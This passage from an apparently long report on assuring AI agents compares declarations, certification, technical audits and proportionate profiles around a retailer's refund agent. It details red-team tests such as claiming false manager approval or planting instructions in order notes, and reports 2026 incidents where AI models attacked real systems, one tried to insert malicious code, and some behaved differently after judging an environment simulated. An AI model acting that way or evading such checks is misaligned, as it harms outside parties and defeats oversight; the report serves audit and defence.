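More seriously, the researchers did not collect either system's data, performance records or documentation, so the trials tested the interviews but not the review of outcomes. Under the researchers' own rule, both systems would presumably have scored 1. The results are decent early evidence that an outsider can find governance problems by asking people about them. They provide little evidence that an outsider can judge a system's results from its records, and none yet that systems improve after an assessment. Kim and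 colleagues acknowledge that showing such improvement would take a randomised study over several years.

### A good certificate and a wrong setting

The main objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is that a certificate shows that a management system is well run but reveals nothing about any particular deployment, such as the retailer's refund agent. Some auditors make this objection too. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article for IT auditors, points out that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO/IEC 42006 covers the assurance of individual AI systems. It recommends both reviewing the controls around a system and directly testing how the system behaves.

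*AI assessments*, by the accountancy body ACCA and the accounting firm EY, separates assessments of governance, of conformity with rules and of performance. It gives ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of the first two. The certification rules in ISO/IEC 42006 are evidently consistent with this classification, since they require every certificate to state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services.

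Defenders of certification can concede its weaknesses and still argue that it provides some assurance. In stage 2, assessors check how people apply the controls in practice, and a company that actually reviews its limits every quarter should find a wrong one sooner. Good management also applies to future systems, whereas a test of a retailer's current refund agent does not help assess another agent it buys later.

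This is plausible, but the Cyber Essentials survey suggested that organisations certified for managing information security can still lack basic controls. Organisations certified for managing AI could easily have similar gaps.

A second reply is that a certificate can be part of a larger check. ISO/IEC notes that a scheme for certifying products or services can incorporate an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating work. The product or service would still need its own assessment.

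The most convincing reply is that the objection applies to what the assessor examined rather than to independent review itself. An assessor can also review the evidence about a single deployment.

### The evidence for the refund agent

An assessor reviewing the retailer's refund agent might request evidence and compare it with the fixed set of claims in the declaration of 1 December.

| Evidence requested | What it could reveal | What it could still miss |
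|---|---|---|
| The payment tool's settings, which an employee exports while the assessor watches | Whether the tool limits refunds to £50 per order today | Another tool, such as store credit, that has no limit |
| The log of changes to those settings since June, with approvals | Any period when somebody raised or removed the limit | Changes elsewhere, such as new instructions to the model |
| Every payment from the agent's account since June, grouped by order and by day | Orders on which the agent paid more than £50 in total, and days with unusually many refunds | Weaknesses that nobody has used yet |
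| All requests that the agent passed to staff, and a sample of the approvals | Whether large requests reach a person who reads them | Customers who gave up before the agent passed on their request |
| A list of the accounts and keys that can issue refunds | Other people or programs that can pay customers | Keys that the IT manager has forgotten |
| The engineer's notes and transcripts from 1 December | Whether the tests took place as the retailer declared | Tricks that the engineer did not think of |

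This is perhaps two or three days' work, and it would give the bank much more than the declaration did. It could also help with both gaps the retailer declared. The assessor can calculate the total refunded on every day since June, and would notice a night on which the agent paid out £49 four hundred times. The assessor could also search the order notes for text that seems to address the agent, and see what the agent did next.

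But records only show what has already happened. Suppose the payment tool releases a refund over £50 only when the request is marked as approved. The exported settings would show this rule, and the assessor would reasonably count it in the retailer's favour. But the settings might not show whether the agent can mark a request as approved itself. If it can, a customer who convinces the agent that a manager has already agreed will get the money, and the file will contain no sign of the problem until somebody tries this.

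## The case for technical audit

The retailer's file didn't show whether the refund agent can mark a request as approved without asking anybody. An auditor can find out in a few minutes by placing an £80 test order, asking for a refund, telling the agent that a manager has already agreed, and watching the bank account. If £80 arrives, the control doesn't work, even though the policy, the exported settings and six months of spotless records were all genuine.

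Supporters of technical audit argue from cases like this that an outsider can't learn from policies or past records how a system would respond to a request nobody has made before.

The argument is stronger for AI agents than for ordinary software. A programmer can read the line of code that rejects refunds over £50 and know how it will treat every refund, but nobody can tell from a model's instructions how it will respond to every customer. A model instructed to reject the same refunds might refuse a polite request but approve a long, confusing one.

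Testing the vendor's product is not enough, because the tests leave out the retailer's own settings. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, makes the same point in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The paper is its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC admits that it has a commercial interest in outside checks.

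### Auditing the refund agent

The auditor begins by recording what they are about to test. For an AI agent, AIUC lists the model version, the agent's instructions, the data it reads, its tools and credentials, its spending limits, the points at which people approve its actions, and the arrangements for monitoring and recovery. A change to any of these can change a result. If the vendor replaces the model after testing, the results apply to the previous system.

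The auditor also has to choose between testing the live system and testing a copy. Tests on a copy can't send real money to the wrong person, but the copy may have different settings. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn auditors not to assume that a test version matches the deployed system. A sensible compromise is to run most tests on the copy, compare its settings with the live ones line by line, and repeat a few harmless tests on the live system.

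Next, the auditor lists everything the agent could do with each of its credentials and compares that list with the permissions the retailer documented. The retailer documented refunds of up to £50, but the credentials might also let the agent issue store credit, cancel orders and change the card that receives a refund. An engineer in a hurry may have used a broad credential because it was the only one available.

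AppSec Labs, a security-testing firm, publishes a checklist of warning signs for this step. They include an agent that can write or delete when it only needs to read, access to bulk operations, irreversible actions with no human step, and "a confirmation the model can supply on the user's behalf". The retailer's system may have the last of these flaws. The firm treats the check as manual work because the tester has to judge the design against what the operator intended. A technical auditor therefore still needs the retailer's documents, at least to know what the retailer meant the agent to be able to do.

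The auditor then attempts a range of refunds. Some should succeed, such as £34 for the broken kettle or exactly £50. These tests are needed because an agent that refused everything would pass every test of forbidden actions while denying customers valid refunds. Other requests should go to staff, such as one for £50.01 or a second £30 refund on the same order. A refund on somebody else's order should fail outright.

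One of the most informative tests bypasses the model. With the retailer's permission, the auditor uses the agent's own credential to send the payment tool a request for £80. If the tool pays, only the model enforces the limit, so the auditor should spend the rest of the week testing the model. If the tool rejects the request, the auditor sends it again, marked as approved. If the tool then pays, it is not checking the agent's claim that a manager approved the payment.

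The approval step includes a person as well as software, so the auditor might also put a few plainly wrong requests in the staff queue, such as an £80 refund on a £20 toaster, and count how many the staff approve. Where agents pass work to each other, AppSec Labs advises testers to check whether the original user's identity and permissions carry through each step. If they don't, the finance agent might treat a customer's request as an instruction from staff because the refund agent passed it on.

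Where a control depends on the model, auditors vary the wording, language, length and tone of the input, and put requests in other places that the model reads, such as order notes. They repeat each attempt because a model can respond differently to the same text. They should decide in advance how many runs to make and what counts as a failure, or they may be tempted to stop after a series of passes.

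After the tests, the auditor checks whether the retailer's logs recorded what happened. The auditor knows which requests they made, so they can identify any that are missing from the logs. AIUC recommends relying on records of actions: the tool requests, the permissions the agent used, the approvals and the results. It advises against treating a model's written reasoning as an authoritative account, because that reasoning may not reflect the steps the model took.

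The auditor also asks someone to stop the agent, because a written emergency procedure is of little use if the only person with the password is unavailable. The auditor times how long staff take to cancel the agent's credentials, checks that it can no longer make payments, and looks for refunds it left unfinished.

The audit report should show what its conclusion covers. AIUC wants it to include the pass criteria, the findings, any repairs and retests, the remaining risk and the conditions for continued use. The retailer fixes what it can before the final version, and the auditor repeats the failed tests and adds some new ones, much as assessors now do for Cyber Essentials Plus. The retailer, not the auditor, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

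### What 300 clean runs are worth

Suppose the limit turns out to depend on the model, and the auditor tries 300 times to get more than £50 without approval. Even if the control blocks every attempt, its failure rate may not be zero.

If the control fails in a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is the same formula that an assessor uses for a sample of records. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the auditor sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

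(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If an auditor runs 300 tests and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true rate were above 1%, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Over 10,000 refunds of the kind tested, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 errors.

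The retailer's engineer tried ten wordings before the declaration of 1 December, and all ten requests went to staff. The approximation is a little rough for so few runs, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, an auditor would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, but it also gives the engineers a specific fault to fix.

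The calculation assumes that runs are independent, which they rarely are in practice. An auditor might write 30 different requests and send each ten times. If the outcome depends mainly on the wording, the ten repeats add little information. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between repeats of the same request. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 1% to more than 5%. If repeats always give the same result, the 300 runs are equivalent to 30, and the bound is almost 10%.

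The runs are also related in other ways. All 300 were devised by one auditor and run in one week on one version of the model. If the agent remembers past conversations, an early test can affect later ones.

Fraudsters cause a different problem. The bound applies to requests like those the auditor sent, in the same proportions. A fraudster who discovers one wording that works will use it every time, and perhaps sell it to others. That wording could succeed close to 100% of the time even if the failure rate across the auditor's requests was 1%.

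For both reasons, the test that bypasses the model can provide more assurance than hundreds of test conversations. If the payment tool rejects every unapproved refund above £50, and the auditor has read the rule and confirmed that the agent can't mark its own requests as approved, further runs add little. The number of runs matters most for controls without such a rule, such as an instruction not to mislead customers about their legal rights.

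### How access limits the conclusion

How much an auditor can conclude depends on their access to the system. An auditor who can only chat with the refund agent through the retailer's website may know less about the limit than an assessor who has read the exported settings.

Brundage and colleagues turn this idea into four AI Assurance Levels. They wrote the levels for audits of companies that develop frontier models (the most capable available), not for companies like the retailer.

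| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months. Auditors test versions of one system from outside and see a few private documents | Basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
| 2, moderate | Months at least. Auditors see partly inside several systems, read internal records and interview staff | Carelessness, selective reporting of good test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine | Problems in areas they did not sample, and long-running concealment |
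| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models, records and staff, and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, and changes that invalidate earlier findings | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams use tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of yet |

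The wording of a conclusion should change with the level. In the team's examples, an auditor at level 1 reports only that three weeks of testing produced no evidence of a particular danger. An auditor at level 2 can report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its rule for releasing a model.

Level 1 was already achievable when the team published the framework in January 2026, and they expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The team thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. At levels 1 and 2, auditors can catch mistakes but are much less likely to catch fraud, so an audit today cannot be relied on to rule out determined deception by the company being audited.

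Some of the framework does not apply to the retailer. It trains no models, so an auditor has no hidden training runs to look for and no need to inspect its computer chips. The retailer can also offer better access than a frontier developer could, because its refund agent is small enough for an auditor to read all the instructions, every permission and the payment tool's code in a few days. However, the retailer can't give anyone access to the model's internals, because the vendor controls the model.

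This suggests a rough equivalent for deployments. An auditor with access only to the customer chat could conclude that 300 attempts failed to get an unapproved refund above £50. An auditor who also had the settings, credentials and logs could conclude that the payment tool enforced the limit during the week of the audit. To conclude that the limit stayed in force until June, they would need to see every change the retailer made in the meantime.

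Brundage and colleagues also describe four ways in which an auditor can be right about what they examined and wrong about the company. All four could happen at the retailer:

- The auditor examines the drafting assistant, and readers assume that the other two systems are just as safe.
- Somebody gives the refund agent a new tool a week after the tests.
- The refund agent and the finance agent each pass on their own, but the refund agent can leave notes that the finance agent treats as instructions from staff.
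- The customer chat withstands every trick, while half the warehouse knows the password to the payment tool's settings page.

The team recommends that frontier developers be audited as whole companies, which would be excessive for most organisations that use AI. An auditor of one of these organisations can at least list the systems they did not examine and the connections they did not test. If any organisation withholds access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it, as the team advises.

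### Technical audits on the market

AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025, is probably the closest thing to a standard technical audit for AI agents. It combines a document review with tests of a specific agent. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and data protection.

Two controls cover an agent's use of tools. Under the first, the organisation should restrict the agent to approved tools, check the details of each request before carrying it out, cap transactions and log every use. Under the second, outside experts test these restrictions at least every three months, checking whether the agent can take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond its scope. The myctrl.tools copy of the second control, *Third-party testing of tool calls*, marks it as mandatory.

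AIUC treats human approval of sensitive actions as a supplementary control, so a bank that cares about approvals above £50 should check whether the retailer chose to include that control. The text of the testing control also sets no minimum number of runs, so a reader has to look in the test report to find out whether "no failures" means none in 10 attempts or none in 10,000.

*What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) describes the certification process from the perspective of Schellman, one of the firms that audit against the standard. The organisation first chooses which agents to certify, typically starting with the riskiest. AIUC identifies gaps and helps the organisation close them. It then tests the agent in production against realistic attacks, including attempts to plant instructions and trigger unsafe tool use. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the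 standard. The process takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

Quarterly tests improve on an annual visit, but the certificate reflects only the yearly audit. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, therefore advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also advises checking which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent" and the vendor decides what to submit. If the retailer's vendor certified its agent with the default settings, the retailer's own limit was not tested.

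In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certification to its STAR registry, so buyers can now find tested agents in the same place as self-assessments. In October, AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' body behind SOC 2. The two describe their joint offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) reports that it combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

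Combining a SOC 2 audit with technical testing makes sense whether or not the two cover everything. A SOC 2 accountant could find that the vendor's refund limits were off for a week in November, which a tester in December would miss. The tester could find that a customer can talk the agent into a refund, which the accountant would have no reason to try. The SOC 2 criteria may soon change, however. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that the AICPA is consulting on new criteria until 15 January 2027.

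BSI launched its own AI assurance schemes in October 2026. They cover high-risk biometric systems, the performance of large language models, and the management of product risks (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The biometric scheme is for systems such as those that identify people at a distance or try to recognise their emotions, and is of no use to the retailer.

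The language-model scheme is more relevant. BSI offers to test a customer's adapted model against measurable criteria for quality, safety and fitness for purpose. This could reveal that the refund agent gives customers bad information about their rights. But an agent that answers well may still have permissions it shouldn't, so the retailer would also need somebody to test what the agent can do with the payment tool.

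All these organisations sell the services they recommend. BSI advertises its audit of operational controls for AIUC-1 in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC describes its business in a KPMG press release as certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. Two of Brundage's co-authors work at AIUC, and several others at organisations that test AI models. Their arguments may still be right, but evidence that certified agents cause less harm would be more persuasive, and none of these organisations has offered any so far.

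### What testing found and missed in 2026

Reports of incidents at two organisations provide better evidence about technical testing than the sellers do. The incidents all occurred during tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, which is very different from handling refunds for kettles. But they show that a system's actual configuration and behaviour can differ from what its operators believe.

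In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during exercises. The written instructions in all four stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended.

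This example strongly supports technical audit. An assessor who read the organisation's instructions would have found the control written there, but anyone who tried to open an outside website from inside the exercise would have discovered the fault, even without knowing how the models work.

The same incidents also show that testing can miss problems testers don't think to look for. Anthropic tests its models extensively before release, but it acknowledges that this testing did not warn it that such serious misbehaviour was possible. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Anthropic expects that other gaps in its testing remain.

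Checking the logs was also difficult. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of model activity and found three of the incidents. It left out a set of records that also involved internet access, and the fourth incident was in that set. An assessor who samples from an incomplete list can miss problems in the same way. A much wider search, of about 481 million records, found no further cases of similar severity.

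Anthropic also withdrew part of its original explanation. It had concluded from the models' written reasoning that they attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After further analysis, it decided that this evidence did not justify such strong claims. In a later check, one type of automatic monitor would have missed the most worrying incident because it too relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. This supports AIUC's advice to rely on records of actions.

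The runs also show why sample size matters. Four of the seven runs behind the incidents were repeats of one exercise, and the model attacked the same target in all four, so an auditor shouldn't count them as four independent pieces of evidence. In another incident, a model stopped its attack once it identified its surroundings as real. But when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same record, it usually continued, so the original run had made it seem more likely to stop than it was.

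In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Staff discovered the problem by watching the network, so auditors have good reason to check a system's outside connections as well as its answers.

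Lagonsin reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026) that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 cases of unsanctioned behaviour. The most serious was an attempt by Claude Mythos 5 to put malicious code into a real open-source project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examines why the model did this. If each case came from a different run, about 16% of the runs included unsanctioned behaviour. At that rate, an auditor who made only three independent runs would see no unsanctioned behaviour 60% of the time.

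Anthropic's results from recreating one of its own incidents are more troubling for anyone who relies on tests. Two newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for the worst older model, and did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. The environment was in fact simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

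A good test result is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test. Newer models may behave better, or they may be better at detecting tests, and the tests so far can't fully separate the two. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to attack anything. Still, an auditor who places twenty orders in one afternoon under the name "Test Customer" makes it easy for the refund agent to detect the test.

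Auditors can reduce the problem by using realistic orders and spreading them over several days. They can also compare their results with live records. If the agent referred every large request to staff during the tests but only 96% in the previous six months, the live figure deserves more weight. Auditors can recommend moving important limits out of the model's instructions and into the payment tool, which will reject an unapproved £80 refund whether or not the model detects that it is being tested.

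## The case for matching depth to access and ability to act

Supporters of a proportionate approach argue that the depth of checking should depend on what a deployment can access, what it can do, and how easily someone can undo its actions. They reason that organisations can't afford to check every system deeply, and that using only light checks would be unsafe. A signed declaration is enough for the retailer's drafting assistant, which can only write, while a week of testing makes sense for its refund agent. A declaration would be far too little for the finance agent, which could send a supplier's money to a stranger.

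Auditing every AI agent is hardest at large companies. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building AI agents on an internal platform (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*). If each employee built one agent and an auditor spent a week on each, the audits would take one person about 400 years. Most of those agents probably can't do enough damage to justify a week-long audit.

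Supporters also argue that the kind of technology is a poor guide to how much checking a system needs. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation* gives the example of a bank that uses one model in three ways: to draft research summaries, to recommend credit decisions to a human underwriter, and to execute payments. If the bank applied one strict rule to all "generative AI", it would check the summaries too much and might check an older payment program too little. If the rule applied only to "agents", a company could escape it by calling its agent a "copilot".

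### What financial regulators ask for

In its June 2026 consultation report on 12 voluntary practices for financial firms that use AI, the Financial Stability Board asked firms to consider proportionality. It suggested more robust practices for large, complex and highly connected firms, and for AI in critical functions. Smaller firms and lower-risk uses might need only some of the practices, or modified versions of them.

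The Board also distinguishes a system's materiality from its risk. Materiality is how important the system is to the firm's survival, its critical operations and its legal duties. Risk depends on the features that could cause harm, such as the system's autonomy, its access to other systems and sensitive data, and the range of actions it can take. An agent with a trivial job can therefore be high-risk. Suppose the retailer used an agent to correct spelling in product descriptions. The business could manage without it, but if the agent logged in with an administrator's password, it could delete every order.

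The Board says firms should assess risk both before and after taking controls into account. For the refund agent, the first assessment covers everything the payment credential allows, and the second covers what remains possible under the £50 cap. The first is a safer basis for choosing how deeply to check, because a retailer that relies on the second assumes that the cap works, which the check is meant to test.

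The Board published its final report on 15 October 2026, with additions on agentic AI. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes one of its case studies, in which a large life insurer found during testing that its agents could be manipulated into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. The practices remain voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks.

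Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). Three months earlier, US banking agencies had left generative and agentic AI out of their revised guidance on managing model risk. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the omission gave banks more flexibility, but think it also left banks unsure what supervisors expect.

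Agreeing that checks should be proportionate is easier than getting two firms to describe the same agent in the same way, so that they could reach the same view of its risk. Certavixx Technologies suggests a standard set of variables for these descriptions, including autonomy, reversibility and how quickly a failure could spread.

### A profile for each deployment

The most detailed scheme so far is the Agent Reliability Profile, a scheme for financial services that Hsu and colleagues published as a working draft in September 2026. Hsu is a former acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks, and several of the team work at MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. The team says the next step is to compile profiles for real deployments, so there is no evidence yet on whether profiles reduce harm.

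A profile covers one deployment. It makes the claim that an agent functions reliably within a stated boundary, which has four parts, or axes: how autonomous the agent is, where it operates, what it may do, and what controls contain it. In the team's notation, the boundary of a deployment *D* is

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where *T* is the autonomy tier, *O* the operating domain, *A⁺* and *A⁻* the permitted and prohibited actions, and *C* the controls. Each part suggests tests that the agent could fail. If the profile prohibits changes to bank details, for example, a tester can check whether the agent's credential allows them.

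The idea for the autonomy tiers came partly from standards for self-driving cars. An agent's tier depends on what it does and who takes over when it can't continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but takes no action | Nobody needs to, because a person does the task |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | That person |
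| T2 | Carries out a task with several steps, but a person approves every important action | The approver |
| T3 | Handles a whole task within set limits, and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a defined hazard | A person, after a handover |
| T4 | Acts within set limits without approval, while software blocks anything outside them | The system itself, by moving to a safe state and telling a person afterwards |

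If an organisation can't specify an agent's limits or who takes over, the agent gets the status U, for "unprofiled". The organisation must then fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

A higher tier does not always mean higher risk. At T3, safety may depend on a bored employee reacting quickly to an alert. Hsu and colleagues note that a well-designed T4 agent with a tested safe state may be safer.

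The operating domain is the context in which the agent should work, including its task, data, customers, jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. The team lists 52 possible uses in finance, from complaint handling to margin calls. An agent should recognise when a request falls outside its domain and stop, refuse or pass it to a person. The retailer would have to describe its own domain, because the team leaves other industries to experts in those fields.

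For actions, the team proposes 12 classes, roughly in order of how hard they are to reverse and how serious their consequences are.

| Class | Example | Can someone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up transactions | Nothing to reverse |
| A2 Analyse | Calculate a score | Nothing to reverse |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo | Fully |
| A4 Recommend or route | Pass a case to a specialist | Fully |
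| A5 Write an internal record | Update a customer's file | Yes |
| A6 Commit an internal change | Close a case | Partly |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | With difficulty |
| A8 Make a bounded transaction | Block a card | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Release a bank transfer | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it can increase other risks |
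| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | Depends on what the new agent does |

The order is only a rough guide. By the team's own labels, a blocked card (A8) is easier to undo than a message to a customer (A7).

The fourth axis covers controls. The team lists 55 in six layers: the model, its tools, the software around it, the computing environment, its links to other agents, and the platform that hosts it. For example, a spending cap belongs to the tool layer, and a human approval step belongs to the surrounding software. The profile records which controls the organisation chose and whether they exist in practice, but doesn't prescribe which ones to use.

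One of the team's examples is a coding agent at T2, which may read code, run tests, draft changes and propose them to colleagues, but may not merge the changes into the main code, put them into live use or read passwords. The list of prohibited actions is as important as the list of permitted ones, because testers can use it to decide what to attempt.

Every profile also has an expiry date and a list of changes that would invalidate it sooner.

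### Why approval logs decide the tier

Under the scheme, an agent belongs in T2 only if its approval log shows that people review what they approve. If the log shows that they accept everything by reflex, the agent belongs in T3, even if its settings require approval.

This rule makes sense because people tend to pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable. Hsu and colleagues cite decades of research on people who supervise automatic systems, including drivers who must take over from self-driving cars. Certavixx Technologies warns of the same decline in attention in finance, where a human check can formally remain in place after it has become routine approval.

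An assessor would judge an approval step by how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them exactly what they are approving. Suppose the retailer's refund agent passed 400 large requests to staff in six months, and staff approved nearly all of them within three seconds each. They can't have checked many of the photographs of broken products.

Other logs are harder to interpret. If the agent's proposals are right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer would reject only about 4 of the 400 and a careless one might reject none, so an assessor can learn little from the difference. The retailer could get a clearer answer by planting wrong requests in the queue, as a technical auditor might, but software would have to block any that the reviewers approved. If it planted 20, a reviewer who caught 18 would be easy to distinguish from one who caught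 2.

Hsu and colleagues list as open questions what catch rate should count as real review and whether reviewers who spot planted errors also handle unusual real cases well. They also want safeguards for employees, since a manager could use the planted errors to punish people. Still, this evidence is hard to replace, because an outside tester can bring their own refund requests but can't recreate how tired staff handle the queue on a Friday afternoon in December. Hsu and colleagues therefore consider an organisation's own approval logs indispensable even at the highest level of assurance.

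### Reading without approval, and paying with one click

Because the scheme separates autonomy from actions, it can lead to judgements that seem backwards at first. Hsu and colleagues argue that, judged on actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than a tool that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. One careless click sends money that the bank may never recover, whereas the agent cannot change any records, even when it works unsupervised.

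The payment tool also shows how an organisation could misclassify a system. A bank might put it in class A3, "draft for a person", which the team labels fully reversible. But if the approver only has to click, the tool has in effect composed a payment. Listing "move funds" (A9) among its actions and counting the click as a control would be more accurate. The bank could then check the approval log for evidence of whether the control works.

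The comparison is less convincing if the reading agent has access to sensitive data. An agent that reads every customer's medical claims and answers questions from the public could reveal one customer's claims to another without changing any records. To address this, the team adds six notes to each profile, including one on how sensitive the data is, and accepts that sensitive data can make a read-only agent much riskier. However, the action classes don't cover leaks and theft through security flaws, and the profile doesn't assess whether an organisation's cyber security is adequate. The Financial Stability Board counts access to sensitive data as a risk in its own right, which seems a better way to decide how deeply to check.

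### Three levels of evidence

The format of a profile stays the same at every level of assurance, while the evidence behind it improves:

- **Level 1, asserted.** The organisation compiles the profile from its own documents and settings, and a named owner signs it. Nobody runs the agent.
- **Level 2, validated.** The organisation tests the agent in its own environment.
- **Level 3, verified.** A qualified independent assessor runs the tests in the organisation's environment and signs a report.

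The team envisages that even Level 1 would add a software check to the organisation's statement. The software would compare the organisation's policies with its actual settings and record any conflict, such as a policy that limits an agent to read-only access when the agent's credential also lets it write.

Levels 1 and 2 are both self-declarations because no outsider examines the evidence, and Level 3 is a technical audit. The scheme therefore has no level for independent assessment, in which an outsider reviews records without running tests. Even if an assessor spent three days reviewing the retailer's settings and six months of its refunds, the profile would stay at Level 1.

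Self-testing can reasonably be placed in the middle. An engineer who sends the payment tool an £80 request learns, with little effort, something that no document would show. The organisation must also keep signed records of its tests so that others can reproduce them. But an outside reader might notice a second payment account that the engineer forgot to test. The two methods catch different mistakes, so it is hard to say that either is always deeper.

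An organisation can reach different levels on different axes. The profile shows all four, and the lowest becomes the headline level:

L_headline = min{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C}

Suppose an independent auditor has tested the refund agent's actions and controls (Level 3 for both). The retailer has tested its own approval process (Level 2), but nobody has tested whether the agent stays within its domain (Level 1). The headline level is min{2, 1, 3, 3} = 1, although the average is 2.25. Another week of independent tests on the payment tool would not raise the headline level. The retailer could raise it to 2 by testing whether the agent refuses to discuss topics outside its domain, such as a customer's mortgage.

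The rule stops a company from advertising its best result. Kim and colleagues similarly let the weakest stage set their overall rating. But an agent with levels 1, 3, 3 and 3 gets the same headline as one that nobody has ever tested, so readers should look at all four numbers.

The headline also doesn't indicate how dangerous an agent is. A harmless drafting assistant could have Level 3 and a finance agent Level 1. Hsu and colleagues suggest Levels 1 and 2 for lower-risk agents and Level 3 for higher-risk ones, but they leave the choice to organisations and regulators and list the link between risk and level as a research question. The most detailed proportionate scheme therefore describes both an agent's risk and the evidence well, but has no rule for matching the two.

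A separate flag shows whether an agent's results are comparable with other organisations' results. For an agent to earn it, an independent assessor must run the agent in a shared test environment, using hidden scenarios that change over time. A small bank that can't afford its own tests could use the results to choose between agents. The flag doesn't raise the headline level, because the shared environment differs from the one where the agent works.

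### One tested platform, many cheap profiles

Assessing 20,000 agents using four axes and three levels would be a lot of work, so the team's solution is to check the platform on which employees build them. Stripe, a payments company, has a platform that connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and its teams continuously create and change agents.

A platform gets its own profile, based on the claim that no agent on it can exceed certain limits. The platform must enforce a maximum autonomy tier in software, make prohibited actions unavailable and keep each session's data separate. It must also use a controlled list of tools and record each session's permissions. The claim covers every agent, so a tester can disprove it with one counterexample.

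After an independent assessor has verified the platform, software can generate Level 1 profiles for the agents on it largely automatically from the platform's records. The company pays for one deep check and thousands of cheap ones, and tests individual agents only where the risk justifies it.

This is probably the only affordable way to cover so many agents, but it concentrates the risk. One faulty tool or one credential with too much access could affect every agent at once, and if the platform's claim fails, every profile that depends on it is invalid. The team acknowledges that nobody yet has a settled method for testing such a claim by attacking a large population of agents.

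The limits also have to be tight enough to be useful. If the retailer's vendor proved that no agent on its platform could refund more than £10,000, the bank still wouldn't know whether the retailer's £50 cap held. A platform profile doesn't cover the quality of an agent's work, so an agent could stay within every limit and still refund the wrong customers.

### Putting numbers on what an agent can do

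The action classes put a £5 refund and a £5 million transfer in the same category, "move funds". In AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, the company proposed measures that would separate them:

- the number and type of financial actions the agent can start
- the maximum value and speed of its transactions
- how many records it can access, and how sensitive they are
- the outside parties it can contact
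- the critical systems and suppliers it depends on
- how many firms or departments share the same model, platform or data source
- the time needed to detect, contain, reverse or correct its mistakes.

AIUC proposed them mainly to help regulators spot risks that many firms share, but they are also useful to a single retailer. A rough upper limit on the loss from a faulty agent is

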